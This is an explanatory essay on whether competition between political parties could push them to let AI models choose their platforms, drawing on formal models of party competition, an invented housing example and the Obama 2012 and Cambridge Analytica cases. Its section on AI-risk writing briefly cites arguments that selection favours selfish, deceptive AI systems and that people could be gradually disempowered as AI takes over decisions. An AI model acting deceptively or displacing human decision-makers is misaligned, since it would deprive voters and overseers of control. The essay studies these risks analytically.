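# How electoral competition could push parties to delegate platform strategy to AI

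## Party platforms and what it means to let AI decide them

A party platform is the set of policy positions and priorities on which a political party asks for votes. In most parliamentary democracies, the party publishes its platform as a manifesto before an election. A party's platform strategy is the set of choices it makes about which positions to take, stress or drop. Parties make these choices partly to win votes and partly because they want certain policies enacted.

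Campaign staff can now use AI models to help with this work. An AI model is a trained AI system. In politics it is usually a language model, which produces text in response to written instructions. Political scientists also use the word "model" for their theories of how elections work, so "formal model" is the safer name for those. If parties that relied on AI models won more votes than parties that did not, competition could push the rest to follow, and the choice of policy might gradually pass from people to software. How worrying that is depends a good deal on what "relying on AI" means, since the phrase covers both a party that uses a chatbot to tidy its leaflets and a party that lets one pick its tax policy.

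### Who settles a platform

According to Braun and Carteny (2026), a small group of specialists usually drafts a party's manifesto, and a party congress representing members and activists then discusses and approves it. They add that a manifesto is also a campaign tool, so its drafters write with supporters and possible voters in mind. How much each group actually decides varies between parties, even within one country.

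The British Conservatives have written their manifestos in a closed process run from the top. According to *Making the manifestos* (Hunter and Delgado, 2024), party headquarters drafts policy using polls and focus groups (moderated discussions among a handful of voters), advisers and friendly think tanks supply ideas, and large donors get a hearing, though outsiders cannot judge how much influence it gives them. Members may send in proposals but have little formal say. Rachel Wolf, who co-wrote the 2019 manifesto, recalled people bringing her suggestions until the day it went to print. Labour's process is longer. It starts with a National Policy Forum of some 200 representatives of local parties, trade unions and MPs, moves to the annual conference, and ends at a "Clause V" meeting, where the leader, senior colleagues, the party's executive and union officials agree what goes in.

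Labour has fought for more than a century over the procedure for writing its manifesto. Pettitt's *The 'How' of Election Manifestos in the British Labour Party* argues that this is because British parties treat the manifesto as a plan for government, so whoever controls the writing controls what a government does. In 2003 the trade union UNISON attacked a Labour government's hospital reform partly because the 2001 manifesto had not mentioned it. Under changes that Tony Blair made in 1998, the party conference could approve the policy forum's documents but not amend them, so members lost much of their say over the content. Pettitt reports that most observers saw this as a victory for the leadership.

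In the United States, by contrast, candidates don't have to run on their party's platform. The Democratic and Republican national conventions normally adopt one every four years, though the Republicans did not adopt a new one in 2020. Candidates win their nominations in primary elections, raise their own money and hire their own consultants. The platform voters see is therefore mostly the candidate's own, and the candidate and a few paid advisers can decide it in an afternoon.

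In a European party with a working congress, many more people can block a change to the platform, which seems to make change slower. *Do more inclusive parties change less?*, a study of 47 parties in 10 countries between 1995 and 2019, finds that parties with more internal democracy change their programmes less. The proposed explanation is that activists care more about policy than leaders do, and that each additional body with a say can block a change. However, formal rules can make a party look more open than it is. Italy's Five Star Movement had its registered members vote online, but on proposals that came from the top. If an AI model's recommendation ever set a party's policy, it would probably happen first where a leader can act alone, as in most American campaigns and a fair number of European parties.

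Manifestos also vary in how binding they are. According to a paper on the website of the ECPR, a European association of political scientists, one should not assume that parties adopt manifestos for the same purpose or take them equally seriously. A British party with a majority can carry out its pledges with little compromise, while a party that governs in coalition has to bargain over them.

### Votes, office and policy

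Party leaders want votes, office and policy, but these goals sometimes conflict. In *Political Parties and Hard Choices*, Müller and Strøm (1999) describe leaders who often have to give up one goal to attain another and who find the choice painful.

Kaare Strøm uses "policy" to mean influence over what the state does. "Office" first meant the private rewards that come with government posts, and later meant control of the posts themselves. According to a post on the LSE blogs, the second definition makes the conflict between office and policy harder to see, since a party in government usually gains influence over policy too. The conflict becomes visible when a party has to give up a pledge to get a ministry, as when a small party joins a coalition by dropping the promise its voters remember best. Votes matter mainly as a means to office and policy, but a party that wins too few gets neither.

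People inside the same party weigh these aims differently, and researchers commonly assume that leaders will trade ideological purity for votes or office more readily than activists will. Circumstances may also matter. *Policy, office and votes*, a survey experiment with youth politicians in Norway, tests whether a party's perceived standing in the polls affects how its politicians think about joining a coalition. Werner and Habersack sorted manifesto passages into an ideological core and a periphery, and found that parties take clearer stances in the core and adapt the periphery more freely. After electoral setbacks, peripheral positions became more extreme while core positions remained stable. A party may therefore be willing to follow the polls on many subjects, but not on the few that are its reason for existing.

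### One party and three housing policies

The Riverside Party, an invented medium-sized party in a country with high rents, must decide what to promise on housing. A five-year rent freeze is the popular option. The party's members want a large public building programme, paid for by a new property tax. The housing experts it consults think planning reform would do most to bring rents down, by letting private developers build more homes on the same land. Suppose the party has the following forecasts, each compared with promising nothing on housing.

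| Policy | Change in vote share | Members who rank it first | Change in number of homes after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent freeze | +1.0 point | 25% | −10,000 |
| Public building | +0.2 point | 60% | +60,000 |
| Planning reform | −0.6 point | 15% | +150,000 |

The numbers are made up and far more certain than any real forecast, but the conflict is real. In *What State Housing Policies Do Voters Want?*, Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2024) surveyed 5,000 residents of American cities and suburbs and had them choose between randomly assembled platforms of three policies each. Between 75% and 90% backed price controls, and similar shares backed subsidies and more public spending on affordable housing. Allowing more market-rate building, which most housing economists favour, drew only middling support, and its opponents cared about it more than its supporters did. The researchers had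 expected voters to give way on housing when other issues were at stake, which would have left politicians free to follow expert advice, but rent control ranked near the top of voters' concerns. The choices were hypothetical and the respondents American, so the result cannot be used to estimate how many votes a real party would lose. It does suggest that a party in Riverside's position could not count on voters being indifferent to planning reform.

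### Five levels of reliance on AI

A party can rely on AI to draft text, test messages, choose which issues to stress, choose positions, and settle conflicts between winning votes and keeping to its principles. Riverside could stop at any of these levels.

The most modest use of AI is drafting. Riverside's leaders have already chosen planning reform, and staff ask a language model to write a manifesto paragraph, a leaflet and a letter to worried members. The wording still needs careful checking, because a manifesto's wording determines what the party has promised. Pettitt contrasts Labour's 1997 promise to halve the time from arrest to sentencing for persistent young offenders with its 2005 version, "your community safer". A draft that replaces a specific target with a vague phrase in this way changes what voters can later hold a government to, and a tired editor could easily miss it.

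Message testing means showing candidate messages to randomly assigned groups and keeping those that move opinion most. Riverside might have a model write fifty arguments for planning reform, then try them on real respondents or on simulated voters, which are AI models prompted to answer as members of the electorate would. In the surveys behind *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025), only a minority of respondents thought that a large increase in a region's housing supply would lower prices or rents. But respondents held their beliefs weakly and their answers shifted, so a good argument may be able to change their minds. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, accept focus groups of simulated voters for narrowing down a list of messages, provided that the party checks the remaining messages on real people before acting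 on them where the stakes are high. They reject such groups as a way to discover how voters make sense of politics in the first place.

A party can change its platform without changing any of its positions, by choosing which issues to stress. A model that ranks topics by predicted votes might put health care at the front of Riverside's campaign and planning reform on page 40 of its manifesto. Stressing one topic leaves less space for others. *Do more inclusive parties change less?* cites earlier work arguing that shifts of emphasis are less noticeable than shifts of position, and so do the party less harm. Letting AI choose the emphasis is an awkward middle case, because Riverside would still be promising planning reform, but ministers find it easier to postpone a pledge that nobody campaigned on.

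Most of what firms sold to campaigns in 2025 and 2026 serves these three levels. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, lists tools that write fundraising emails (Quiller), generate advertisements (BattlegroundAI) and compile research on candidates (RivalMind AI). This fits the finding in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (2026) that American campaign professionals use AI mainly behind the scenes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a newer product that holds text conversations with thousands of voters a day, records what they care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. Campaigns use the answers to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026).

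Using AI to choose positions goes further than using it to test messages. Riverside's strategists now ask the model which of the three policies to stand on, and the leadership adopts the rent freeze because the forecast favours it. This changes what the party would do in government. Danish artists delegated the whole choice in 2022, when they founded a party and had an AI model generate its policy goals. Parties may use the same software to choose positions as to test messages, so it helps to classify uses by the decision being made rather than by product. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that simulated focus groups carry almost no risk in an internal brainstorm, but that a party should not use them to decide whether to enter an alliance. Message testing can also affect which positions a party holds. If all fifty arguments for planning reform fail in testing,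 someone at headquarters will propose dropping the policy.

Party leaders who agree on the forecasts still face the hardest choice, which is how to weigh votes against their other goals. Suppose Riverside's leaders accept every figure in the table. Switching from planning reform to the rent freeze would gain 1.6 points of vote share but result in 160,000 fewer homes, and either policy would disappoint most members. The leaders can't learn from a survey how many homes a point of vote share is worth, because that depends on what the party is for. A language model will give an answer if asked, but that answer will reflect some weighting of votes, homes and members' wishes, which may come from the instructions, the model's training or the way a staffer happened to phrase the question.

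Riverside could let a model choose its position but still decide for itself how to trade votes against housing. Its leaders might ask the model for a policy that adds at least 50,000 homes and loses the party no more than half a point of vote share. On the figures above, public building meets that rule. Telling the model to maximise votes is also a human decision, but a much more sweeping one, because it settles every later conflict between votes and other goals in favour of votes before anyone has looked at the conflict.

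The last two levels, choosing positions and settling conflicts between winning votes and keeping to principle, are where a party exercises substantive political judgment. Drafting and message testing concern how to present a policy the party already has, and choosing emphasis is a borderline case.

A party can delegate each of these choices to a different degree. Delegation means letting an AI model's output settle a choice in practice, whether or not a person formally approves it. Riverside could delegate its leaflets completely, with nobody reading them before they go out, but take only advice on housing. The leader has taken advice if they read the forecast, weigh it against what members want and experts recommend, and might well have decided otherwise. If the leader approves whatever policy tops the model's list, and would have approved a different one had it ranked first, the party has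 delegated its housing policy.

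## Why elections might favour parties that let AI decide

Party leaders could hand their housing policy to an AI model because they trust it. They could also do it reluctantly, because parties that refuse keep losing. The argument that elections would produce this second outcome has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Parties that rely on AI models make better strategic choices than parties that do not.
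2. Better strategic choices win votes.
3. Parties that win votes survive, or other parties copy them.
4. Reliance on AI therefore spreads from party to party, whatever any one party would prefer.

"Reliance" on AI can mean taking its advice or delegating decisions to it, and the premises could all be true of parties that only take advice. For elections to favour delegation in particular, a leader who approves whatever the model recommends would have to do better than one who reads the recommendation and sometimes overrules it. That is a further claim, and it fails if the second leader catches enough of the model's mistakes.

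Two well-known papers on AI risk make similar arguments about companies, armies and states. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects AI to end up making "the high-level strategic decisions now reserved for CEOs or politicians". In his account, people check the AI's work carefully at first and stop after months without a mistake, and companies and countries that hold out lose to those that don't. The competition he describes is economic or national, and politicians appear only as people whose decisions AI might take over. Hendrycks is also mainly concerned with which AI systems spread, and fears it will be the selfish and deceptive ones, whereas the argument about parties concerns the spread of a way of running a party.

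*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Decision-makers at all levels come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is, while elections continue but matter less. The paper lists rivalry with other states, cheaper administration and tighter control as pressures on states, but not rivalry between parties. It counts voting among the ways people keep the state in line with their wishes, so party rivalry is a more uncomfortable case, because elections themselves then push decisions away from people.

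*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about parties does not require that assumption, only that models choose platforms better than party staff do.

### The median voter

Choosing better positions can win a party votes only if some positions attract more voters than others. Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) gives the standard account, in which policy positions are points on a line and voters choose the nearest party. Suppose the only issue in the Riverside Party's country is a legal cap on yearly rent increases, and voters want the following.

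| Preferred cap | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters | 25% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15% |

Riverside proposes a 2% cap, and its only rival, the Harbour Party, proposes 8%. Voters who want 4% are closer to Riverside, which wins by 65% to 35%. If Harbour moves to 4%, it attracts everyone who wants 4% or more and wins by 55% to 45%. Riverside's best reply is to propose 4% as well and split the vote. The median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, wants 4%, so no other cap can beat it (the median voter result).

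An AI model's forecasts are useful to parties only because parties don't fully know what voters want. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2005), in *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition*, point out that politicians are usually unsure what voters want, however many polls they run, and that Democrats argued fiercely about John Kerry's defeat even after the votes were in.

The median result also depends on there being two parties. In *A Dynamic Model of Party Differentiation Under Electoral Competition* (Liu and Lin, 2026), two parties that care only about their share of seats stay together in the centre, while three or more can drift apart. Whether they do depends on factors including how broad each party is internally and how the electoral system turns votes into seats. A strategist therefore has a harder problem in a five-party system than in a two-party one, and perhaps more use for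 AI.

### Parties that search for votes

In 1992, Kollman, Miller and Page simulated elections between two parties whose only information came from polls. They gave the parties three different search methods and got similar results from each, with the parties tending to converge. The researchers concluded that convergence doesn't depend much on how intelligent the parties are. This counts against the idea that elections reward the cleverest strategist, because clever and clumsy parties end up with similar platforms. The researchers also found that when the issues are complex, a party that keeps adapting may be unable to defeat a well-positioned incumbent.

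Bendor and colleagues proved a more general result. In their formal model, the winner of an election keeps its platform and the loser sometimes tries a new one. A new platform can replace the old only by beating it, so the winning platform never changes to one that voters as a whole like less. If one platform beats all others, the governing party eventually adopts it. This holds whether the challenger wants to maximise votes, wants to serve an ideology or has no coherent aim, provided that it occasionally tries each possible platform.

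That supports the "whatever any one party would prefer" part of the argument, but it also weakens the case for AI. In this formal model, elections select platforms, and almost any way of choosing platforms, even guessing, eventually reaches the winning one. A better method mostly saves time. Suppose Harbour is governing on a 6% cap, and two of the five possible caps, 2% and 4%, would beat it. If Riverside picks a cap at random before each election, it has a 40% chance of finding one and will need two and a half elections on average, or about ten years if elections are held every four years. With a reliable forecast, it would win the next election. Ten years in opposition is a long time for a party leader, so the time saved may be enough to make the forecast attractive.

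The case for AI is stronger when an election is decided on many issues, because there is then usually no platform that beats every other. A majority may prefer platform A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. Whatever platform the government chooses, some other platform would defeat it, so a challenger that could always find that platform would win every time. Writing about human advisers in 2005, Bendor and colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably find the most popular platform to run against the government's, which they called "asking a lot of any decision maker or advisor".

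Laver (2005), in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition*, extended this kind of simulation to several parties, each following a simple rule.

| Rule | What the party does |
|---|---|
| Sticker | Never changes its position |
| Aggregator | Moves to the average position of its own supporters |
| Hunter | Repeats its last move if that gained votes, otherwise tries another direction |
| Predator | Moves towards the largest party |

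Lehrer and Schumacher report in *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator* that the Hunter rule is good at finding clusters of voters, even though a Hunter knows only whether its last move worked. But a Hunter can lose to a party that stands still. If Harbour sticks to a 4% cap, any move Riverside makes away from 4% puts Riverside in the minority. A Predator has the opposite problem, because it has to share the largest party's voters once it reaches that party's position.

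Fowler and Laver (2008), in *A tournament of party decision rules*, invited researchers to submit rules and ran them against one another in long simulations. The most successful rule settled for a good enough result instead of trying to maximise votes in the short run, and it was "parasitic" on choices made elsewhere in the system. So asking an AI model to maximise votes at every election might not be a party's best strategy, even for winning votes.

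Parties in a simulation can also go out of business. Laver took first steps towards this in 2005, and Laver and Sergenti (2011), in *Party Competition*, set out a full version in which parties are born and die. As Laver explains in *Party competition Ch6*, the code for one of the book's simulations, each party has a "fitness" that combines its past and present vote shares:

new fitness = α × old fitness + (1 − α) × latest vote share

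Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a party's past results count towards its fitness. A party dies if its fitness falls below a survival threshold. With α at 0.5 and a threshold of 10%, a party with a fitness of 14% survives one election at 8% of the vote, because its fitness only falls to 11%. A second election at 8% lowers its fitness to 9.5%, and it dies. New parties appear where voters are unhappy with the existing parties, and no party dies if only two are left.

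### How a way of deciding spreads

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. They do not involve genes, so they can also apply to parties. For selection to favour reliance on AI, parties must differ in how much they rely on it (variation). Those that rely on it more must survive or attract imitators at a higher rate (differential success, or "differential fitness" in biology). Parties that rely on AI at one election must also do so at the next, and their imitators must copy that reliance rather than something else (retention).

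The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, gives the speed at which one type displaces another. For two types of party, it can take this form:

x′ = x × f_A / f̄, where f̄ = x × f_A + (1 − x) × f_H

- x is the share of parties that rely on AI before an election, and x′ is their share after it.
- f_A is the fitness of these parties: the number of AI-reliant parties after the election for each one before it.
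- f_H is the same figure for parties that leave strategy to humans.
- f̄ is the average fitness of all parties. Dividing by it makes the two shares add up to 1.

Suppose that two parties out of ten rely on AI, and that after an election one of the other eight copies them. Then x is 0.2, f_A is 3/2 and f_H is 7/8. The average is 1, and the AI-reliant share rises from 20% to 30%. If f_A and f_H stayed the same, the share would reach 42% after the next election and 56% after the one following. If f_A equals f_H, the shares don't change. The numbers are invented, and realistic ones would depend on how many votes parties gain by relying on AI.

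Fitness in this equation is measured in parties rather than votes. Riverside might gain a point of vote share at every election for twenty years by letting AI decide its platform strategy, but if no rival disbands or copies it, the equation predicts that the practice will not spread.

Laver and Sergenti tried a version of this in which new parties tend to adopt rules whose users have won many votes. The parties could choose from 175 variants of five rules. According to Laver's notes to *Party competition Ch8*, one variant can drive out all the others and dominate for several thousand elections before another replaces it. With an election every four years, a thousand elections would take 4,000 years.

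Lehrer and Schumacher got a different result by changing what unsuccessful parties do. Their parties cared about office and policy, and a party that was dissatisfied with its rule chose another at random. None of the five rules took over. Each typically ended up with about a fifth of the parties, which is roughly what one would expect from random choice. This shows that a successful method spreads only if losing parties copy the winners after abandoning what failed. Parties that cared only about policy rarely changed their rule.

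### Elimination, imitation and anticipation

Reliance on AI could spread because parties without it disappear. This is the route most like natural selection and probably the slowest, since a large party can lose several elections in a row and remain large. Small parties are more likely to disappear, especially where a party needs a minimum share of the vote to enter parliament.

In the United States, elections mainly eliminate candidates, who choose their own platforms and often leave politics after a defeat. Candidates form a much larger population than the two big parties, with 435 seats in the House of Representatives contested every two years. However, Montgomery (2011), in a dissertation that treats American party competition as an evolutionary process, shows that candidates evolve as a population only when they face common selection pressures. A Democrat in a safe city district may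 not face the same pressures as one in a marginal rural district.

Imitation is faster. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome was so successful that even its bitterest rivals now imitate it. Anyone can download Chrome and see what it does, but Harbour can see Riverside's rent freeze without knowing how Riverside chose it. Harbour's easiest response is to promise a rent freeze too. Fowler and Laver's winning rule did well partly by exploiting other rules' choices, and a human strategist can do the same with a rival's AI. An AI-reliant party's policies might therefore spread much faster than its method. Consultants and software firms could carry the method from one campaign to another, and they have a commercial interest in crediting the software with the win.

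In anticipatory adoption, a party adopts AI because it expects its rivals to, before anyone has evidence that AI wins votes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in the economy, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. A party that dismissed its pollsters and stopped training policy staff could come to depend on AI in the same way, even if AI had never won it a vote.

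In that case, elections have not selected anything. The party needs only a belief about its rivals, which may be false, so wide use of AI among parties does not show that it helps them win.

The advantage may also disappear once every party uses the tool. If good forecasts lead both Riverside and Harbour to a 4% cap, neither gains from them. But if voters' views then shifted, a party that had given up forecasting could fall behind, so both might keep paying for it.

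### Few parties and few elections

Parties fit the theory of selection poorly because there are very few of them and they rarely compete. Suppose that relying on AI raises a party's chance of beating its one rival from 50% to 55%, which would be a large effect for a single tool. Over ten elections, or forty years, the AI-reliant party would still have about a one in four chance of losing more often than it won. Observers could not tell from these results that its method was better, and the rival might well conclude that it was worse.

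Parties also find it hard to learn from election results. Bendor and colleagues note that even a sophisticated party would struggle to separate the effect of its platform from chance, and would be tempted to second-guess its strategy after a loss. A party that won with AI during an economic boom may keep the AI for the wrong reason, and one that lost with it during a scandal may drop it. Voters' opinions also change, so a method that suited one electorate may not suit the next. Geyer and Mellacher (2024) observe that almost all spatial models hold these opinions fixed, although most scholars who use the models agree that opinions change.

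Retention looks to me like the weakest of the three conditions.

A party's way of deciding depends on its leader, a few advisers and their contracts, and a defeat often removes all of them. Even a winning party may change leaders before the next election, and the new leader may bring different advisers. A party that uses a language model in both 2026 and 2030 will almost certainly use a different model the second time, and that model may give different advice. A win in 2026 would then be weak evidence that the new model advises well, and a rival that started using AI because of that win would copy little of how the winner made its decisions.

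## What Obama 2012 and Cambridge Analytica show

Parties relied on statistics to run their campaigns long before language models could advise them. In data-driven campaigning, staff use voter records, statistical prediction and experiments to decide whom to contact and what to say. The most admired example is Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, and the most feared is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that closed in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook data. Both had a reputation for winning elections with data. If they deserved it, there is a precedent for the argument that competition will push parties towards AI.

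### How the Obama campaign used data

The campaign started with a list of voters. American states keep public files that record who has registered and who voted in past elections, but not whom they voted for. As Nickerson and Rogers (2014) explain in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, analysts add census figures, past results from each neighbourhood, phone numbers bought from data firms and anything voters have told the campaign themselves. (David Nickerson directed experiments for the Obama campaign.) Most of the data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases, which journalists emphasised, added nothing to a forecast once analysts knew a person's past behaviour. Eitan Hersh's *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) similarly argues that campaigns learn about voters mainly from public records, and know little about them where a state records little.

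In 2008, Obama's staff kept information about voters separate from records of the campaign's contacts with them, because different consultants had built the databases. For 2012, the staff wrote a program called Narwhal to merge the campaign's records. In *How Obama's Team Used Big Data to Rally Voters* (MIT Technology Review, 2012), the journalist Sasha Issenberg described how they used the merged records.

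Analysts gave every voter a set of scores. A turnout score was the probability that a person would vote, and a support score, from 0 to 100, was the probability that they preferred Obama. To produce these scores in 2008, call centres held 5,000 to 10,000 short interviews a week in each battleground state (a state that either candidate might win). Software then looked for patterns linking the answers to as many as a thousand facts about each person, which let the campaign estimate the views of people it had never called. Someone with a support score of 90 and a turnout score of 30 was worth reminding to vote, while reminding someone with a support score of 10 would probably help the Republican. A support score of 50 was harder to use because the voter might be torn between the parties, or the campaign might know very little about them.

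The forecasts were accurate, though a campaign can predict votes well without being able to change them. On election day in 2012, analysts looked up the 103,508 people in Hamilton County, Ohio, who had voted early and predicted that 56.4% of them had chosen Obama. The first count gave him 56.6%.

The campaign ran experiments to find voters it could persuade. In March 2012 it sent randomly chosen voters different series of letters about Obama's health-care policies and surveyed them by phone. Older women thought better of the policies after reading about preventive care, and younger women after reading about contraceptive coverage. In July, messages about equal pay and women's health worked best on voters with support scores between about 20 and 40, whom a traditional campaign would have dismissed as Republicans. Volunteers also attempted 500,000 persuasive conversations in February. Follow-up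 polling showed which kinds of people's views had shifted, and analysts used the results to score voters from 0 to 10 on how likely one conversation was to win them over.

The campaign also used these scores to buy television time. For $350,000, the research firm Rentrak matched the campaign's list of persuadable voters to cable companies' billing records and reported what those households watched, without identifying them. A program called the Optimizer divided the day into 96 quarter-hours on each of 60 channels and ranked the slots by the number of persuadable voters they reached per dollar. For example, a late-night rerun that reached 2,000 of these voters for $500 would rank above an evening news slot that reached 10,000 for $5,000, because the rerun reached twice as many per dollar.

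Fundraising emails were the easiest to test, because staff could send different versions to random groups of supporters and count the donations. With the merged records, they could also see which kinds of supporters responded to each version. They learned that small gestures, such as signing the president's birthday card, made supporters more likely to get involved in other ways later.

### How many votes it won

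The best evidence on what the 2012 campaigns achieved concerns turnout. American presidential candidates compete for electoral votes state by state, so both campaigns concentrated on battleground states and ignored most others. But television signals cross state borders, so viewers around Boston see the same news and advertisements whether they live in New Hampshire, which was a battleground, or in Massachusetts, which Obama was certain to win. Only those in New Hampshire got large numbers of calls, letters and knocks on the door. Enos and Fowler (2015), in *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, compared turnout on either side of such borders across the country.

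They measured effort by the calls, letters and door knocks that Mitt Romney's campaign attempted in each state, weighted by their approximate cost (30 cents, 75 cents and $3). Nevada received the most, worth about $3.40 for each eligible voter. They then fitted an equation to records covering 119 million people. In simplified form it is:

turnout = b × effort + market + personal characteristics

- Effort runs from 0 in states that the campaign ignored to 1 in Nevada.
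- Market is a separate constant for each television market, so that the equation compares only people who watch the same stations.
- Personal characteristics are race, income and gender.
- b is the difference in turnout between a state with no effort and the state with the most.

They estimated that campaigning raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily contested states and brought out about 2.6 million extra voters nationally. Turnout on the two sides of these borders had barely differed in 2010, when there was no presidential race, so the campaigns probably caused the gap.

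Both campaigns contributed to this large effect. Enos and Fowler found an increase of 11.3 points among likely Republicans and 10.8 points among likely Democrats. Romney's data science team was less than a tenth the size of Obama's, yet his campaign mobilised its supporters about as well. Enos and Fowler acknowledge that Democrats may be harder to mobilise, in which case Obama's campaign could have been more skilful and still only matched Romney's. They attribute most of the effect to the number of door knocks, calls and letters, which better voter records had made easier to organise.

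Other researchers have found a modest advantage for Obama. Aaron Strauss used similar data and estimated smaller turnout effects but a notable gap between the campaigns. Enos and Fowler reply in *The surprising parity of the 2012 ground game* (2014) that Strauss matched voters by their turnout scores, which themselves differed between contested and uncontested states. The political scientists John Sides and Lynn Vavreck looked at where the candidates opened field offices, the local bases from which volunteers work. Sides reported in Washington Monthly that one Obama office in a county was associated with an extra 0.3 points of vote share, about twice the figure for a Romney office. Without any offices, Obama would have received about 248,000 fewer votes and very narrowly lost Florida. Darr and Levendusky credit the offices with as much as half of Obama's margin in some places in *When placed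 strategically, campaign field offices can be very important* (2014). All of these figures include the work of volunteers as well as analysts.

Nickerson and Rogers tried to separate the two, using hypothetical numbers for Florida. If a persuasive message raises Obama's support by 2 points on average and the campaign can reach half of the state's 8.5 million voters, contacting everyone it can reach wins 85,000 votes. If the message backfires on a fifth of voters and analysts can identify them, leaving them alone raises the total to 102,000, a gain of 17,000. Similar reasoning gives another 8,525 votes from using scores instead of neighbourhood results to decide whom to remind to vote. Together, the two gains equal about a third of Obama's winning margin in Florida, on assumptions that Nickerson and Rogers call fairly generous. Their formula for mobilisation also shows that the scores only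 multiply the effect of contacting people, so better targeting adds nothing if the calls and letters don't work. Nickerson told The Intercept (2015) that no one could quantify the value that big data had added.

Obama's victory was much larger than any of these gains. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Election Results for the U.S. President, the U.S. Senate*, he won 51.06% of the vote to Romney's 47.20%, a margin of nearly five million votes, and 332 electoral votes to 206. He would still have won without Florida, Ohio and Virginia, and his next narrowest win was Colorado, by 5.4 points. *The role of Data on the Obama Re‐Elect* (2012), an insider's account of the data team's work, rejects the idea that technology won the election: "Obama won because he was the better candidate." Gains of this size might have decided a closer contest. The 2000 election was decided by 537 votes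 in Florida, and even the smaller of the two gains Nickerson and Rogers estimated would have reversed the result.

### How long the lead lasted

Volunteers for Romney's campaign were supposed to use an app called Orca to report who had voted on election day, so that staff could chase supporters who had not. The app broke down, and Babelniche's *Big Data Comes to Politics* (2013) calls it a "total fiasco". Its failure can hardly explain a gap of five million votes, since it was a tool for a single day. Enos and Fowler's turnout figures also include whatever harm it did, and they still show the two sides roughly level.

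A more serious weakness was that Romney's staff could not work out their opponents' strategy, even though they met regularly to study where Obama travelled and advertised. In September they noticed that he had aired 68 advertisements in one week in Dothan, Alabama, a safely Republican area whose stations reached only about 9,000 voters across the border in Florida. They had no way to reconstruct the calculation that led him to advertise there.

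After losing in 2012, the Republican Party openly set out to copy the Obama campaign's methods. The Republican National Committee's review of the defeat, *Growth & Opportunity Project* (2013), included chapters on generating better data and building an analytics institute. According to Campaigns & Elections, it conceded that the Democrats had "the clear edge on new media and ground game". PBS reported that by the spring of 2014 the committee had a single file on 190 million voters, which it planned to give to Republican campaigns for free, along with two apps for canvassers and software for predicting how people would vote. According to WNYC's *One Year After Party 'Autopsy,' GOP Touts Progress* (2014), one of the people who wrote the review was already crediting a new canvassing app with helping David Jolly win a special election in Florida, though nobody had tested whether it did.

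The Republicans therefore had versions of the main tools within about eighteen months. Skill may have taken longer. In *Prototype Politics* (2016), Daniel Kreiss traces the Democrats' lead to years of investment, and to staff who moved between campaigns and founded firms that served the next one. A party can't buy that experience as quickly as it can buy software. But the lead had changed hands before. In 2004, George W. Bush's successful re-election campaign was ahead in microtargeting, which means sending voters different messages based on their recorded or predicted traits. His party did little to preserve the advantage, and by 2006 the Democrats had caught up and begun to pull ahead. On this evidence, a lead in campaign technology lasts for one or two presidential elections, which is too short to eliminate the other party but long enough to frighten it into spending money.

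Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign had the Democrats' accumulated data and some of Obama's analysts, but she lost. According to *The Washington Post*, a program called Ada ran about 400,000 simulations of the race a day to help her staff decide where she should appear and advertise. Clinton never visited Wisconsin during the general election and lost it by about 23,000 votes. She also narrowly lost Michigan and Pennsylvania, and losing all three states lost her the presidency, although she won nearly 2.9 million more votes than Donald Trump nationally.

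Polls in those states had underestimated Trump's support. If a campaign bases its forecasts on polls that share an error, a better program for allocating money will still send it to the wrong places. Clinton lost Pennsylvania despite campaigning hard there, and she might have done worse overall without Ada, so her defeat does not prove that Ada's recommendations were bad. But it does show that a party can have the more sophisticated data operation, trust it, and lose to a candidate who was dismissive of such operations.

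### Cambridge Analytica

People conflated three claims in the Cambridge Analytica scandal: that personal data was taken, that the data could be used to predict personality, and that the company had changed votes. The evidence is strong for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, got roughly 300,000 Facebook users to install a personality quiz app. Facebook's rules then allowed apps to also collect information about users' friends, and the company later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan passed data on Americans to SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent group. In February 2018 Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, told a British parliamentary committee that the firm had no Facebook data. A month later Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told the same committee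 that the firm had built its work on Kogan's data.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018. It also concluded that an SCL company had committed serious breaches and would have faced a substantial fine had it not already been insolvent. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, later told MPs that she had passed information to the Insolvency Service, which barred Nix from serving as a company director.

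Some journalists overlooked this in October 2020, when the ICO (2020) wrote to the committee's chairman about the results of its investigation. City A.M.'s *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* quotes Denham's view that the firm was "not involved in the EU referendum campaign in the UK". Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and not an official report, and that informed critics had never alleged the connection it dismissed. When Denham next appeared before MPs, one of them raised further evidence, published since the letter by Brittany Kaiser, another former employee. The dispute was about whom the firm had worked for. As a data protection regulator, the ICO had no means of measuring whether anybody had changed their vote.

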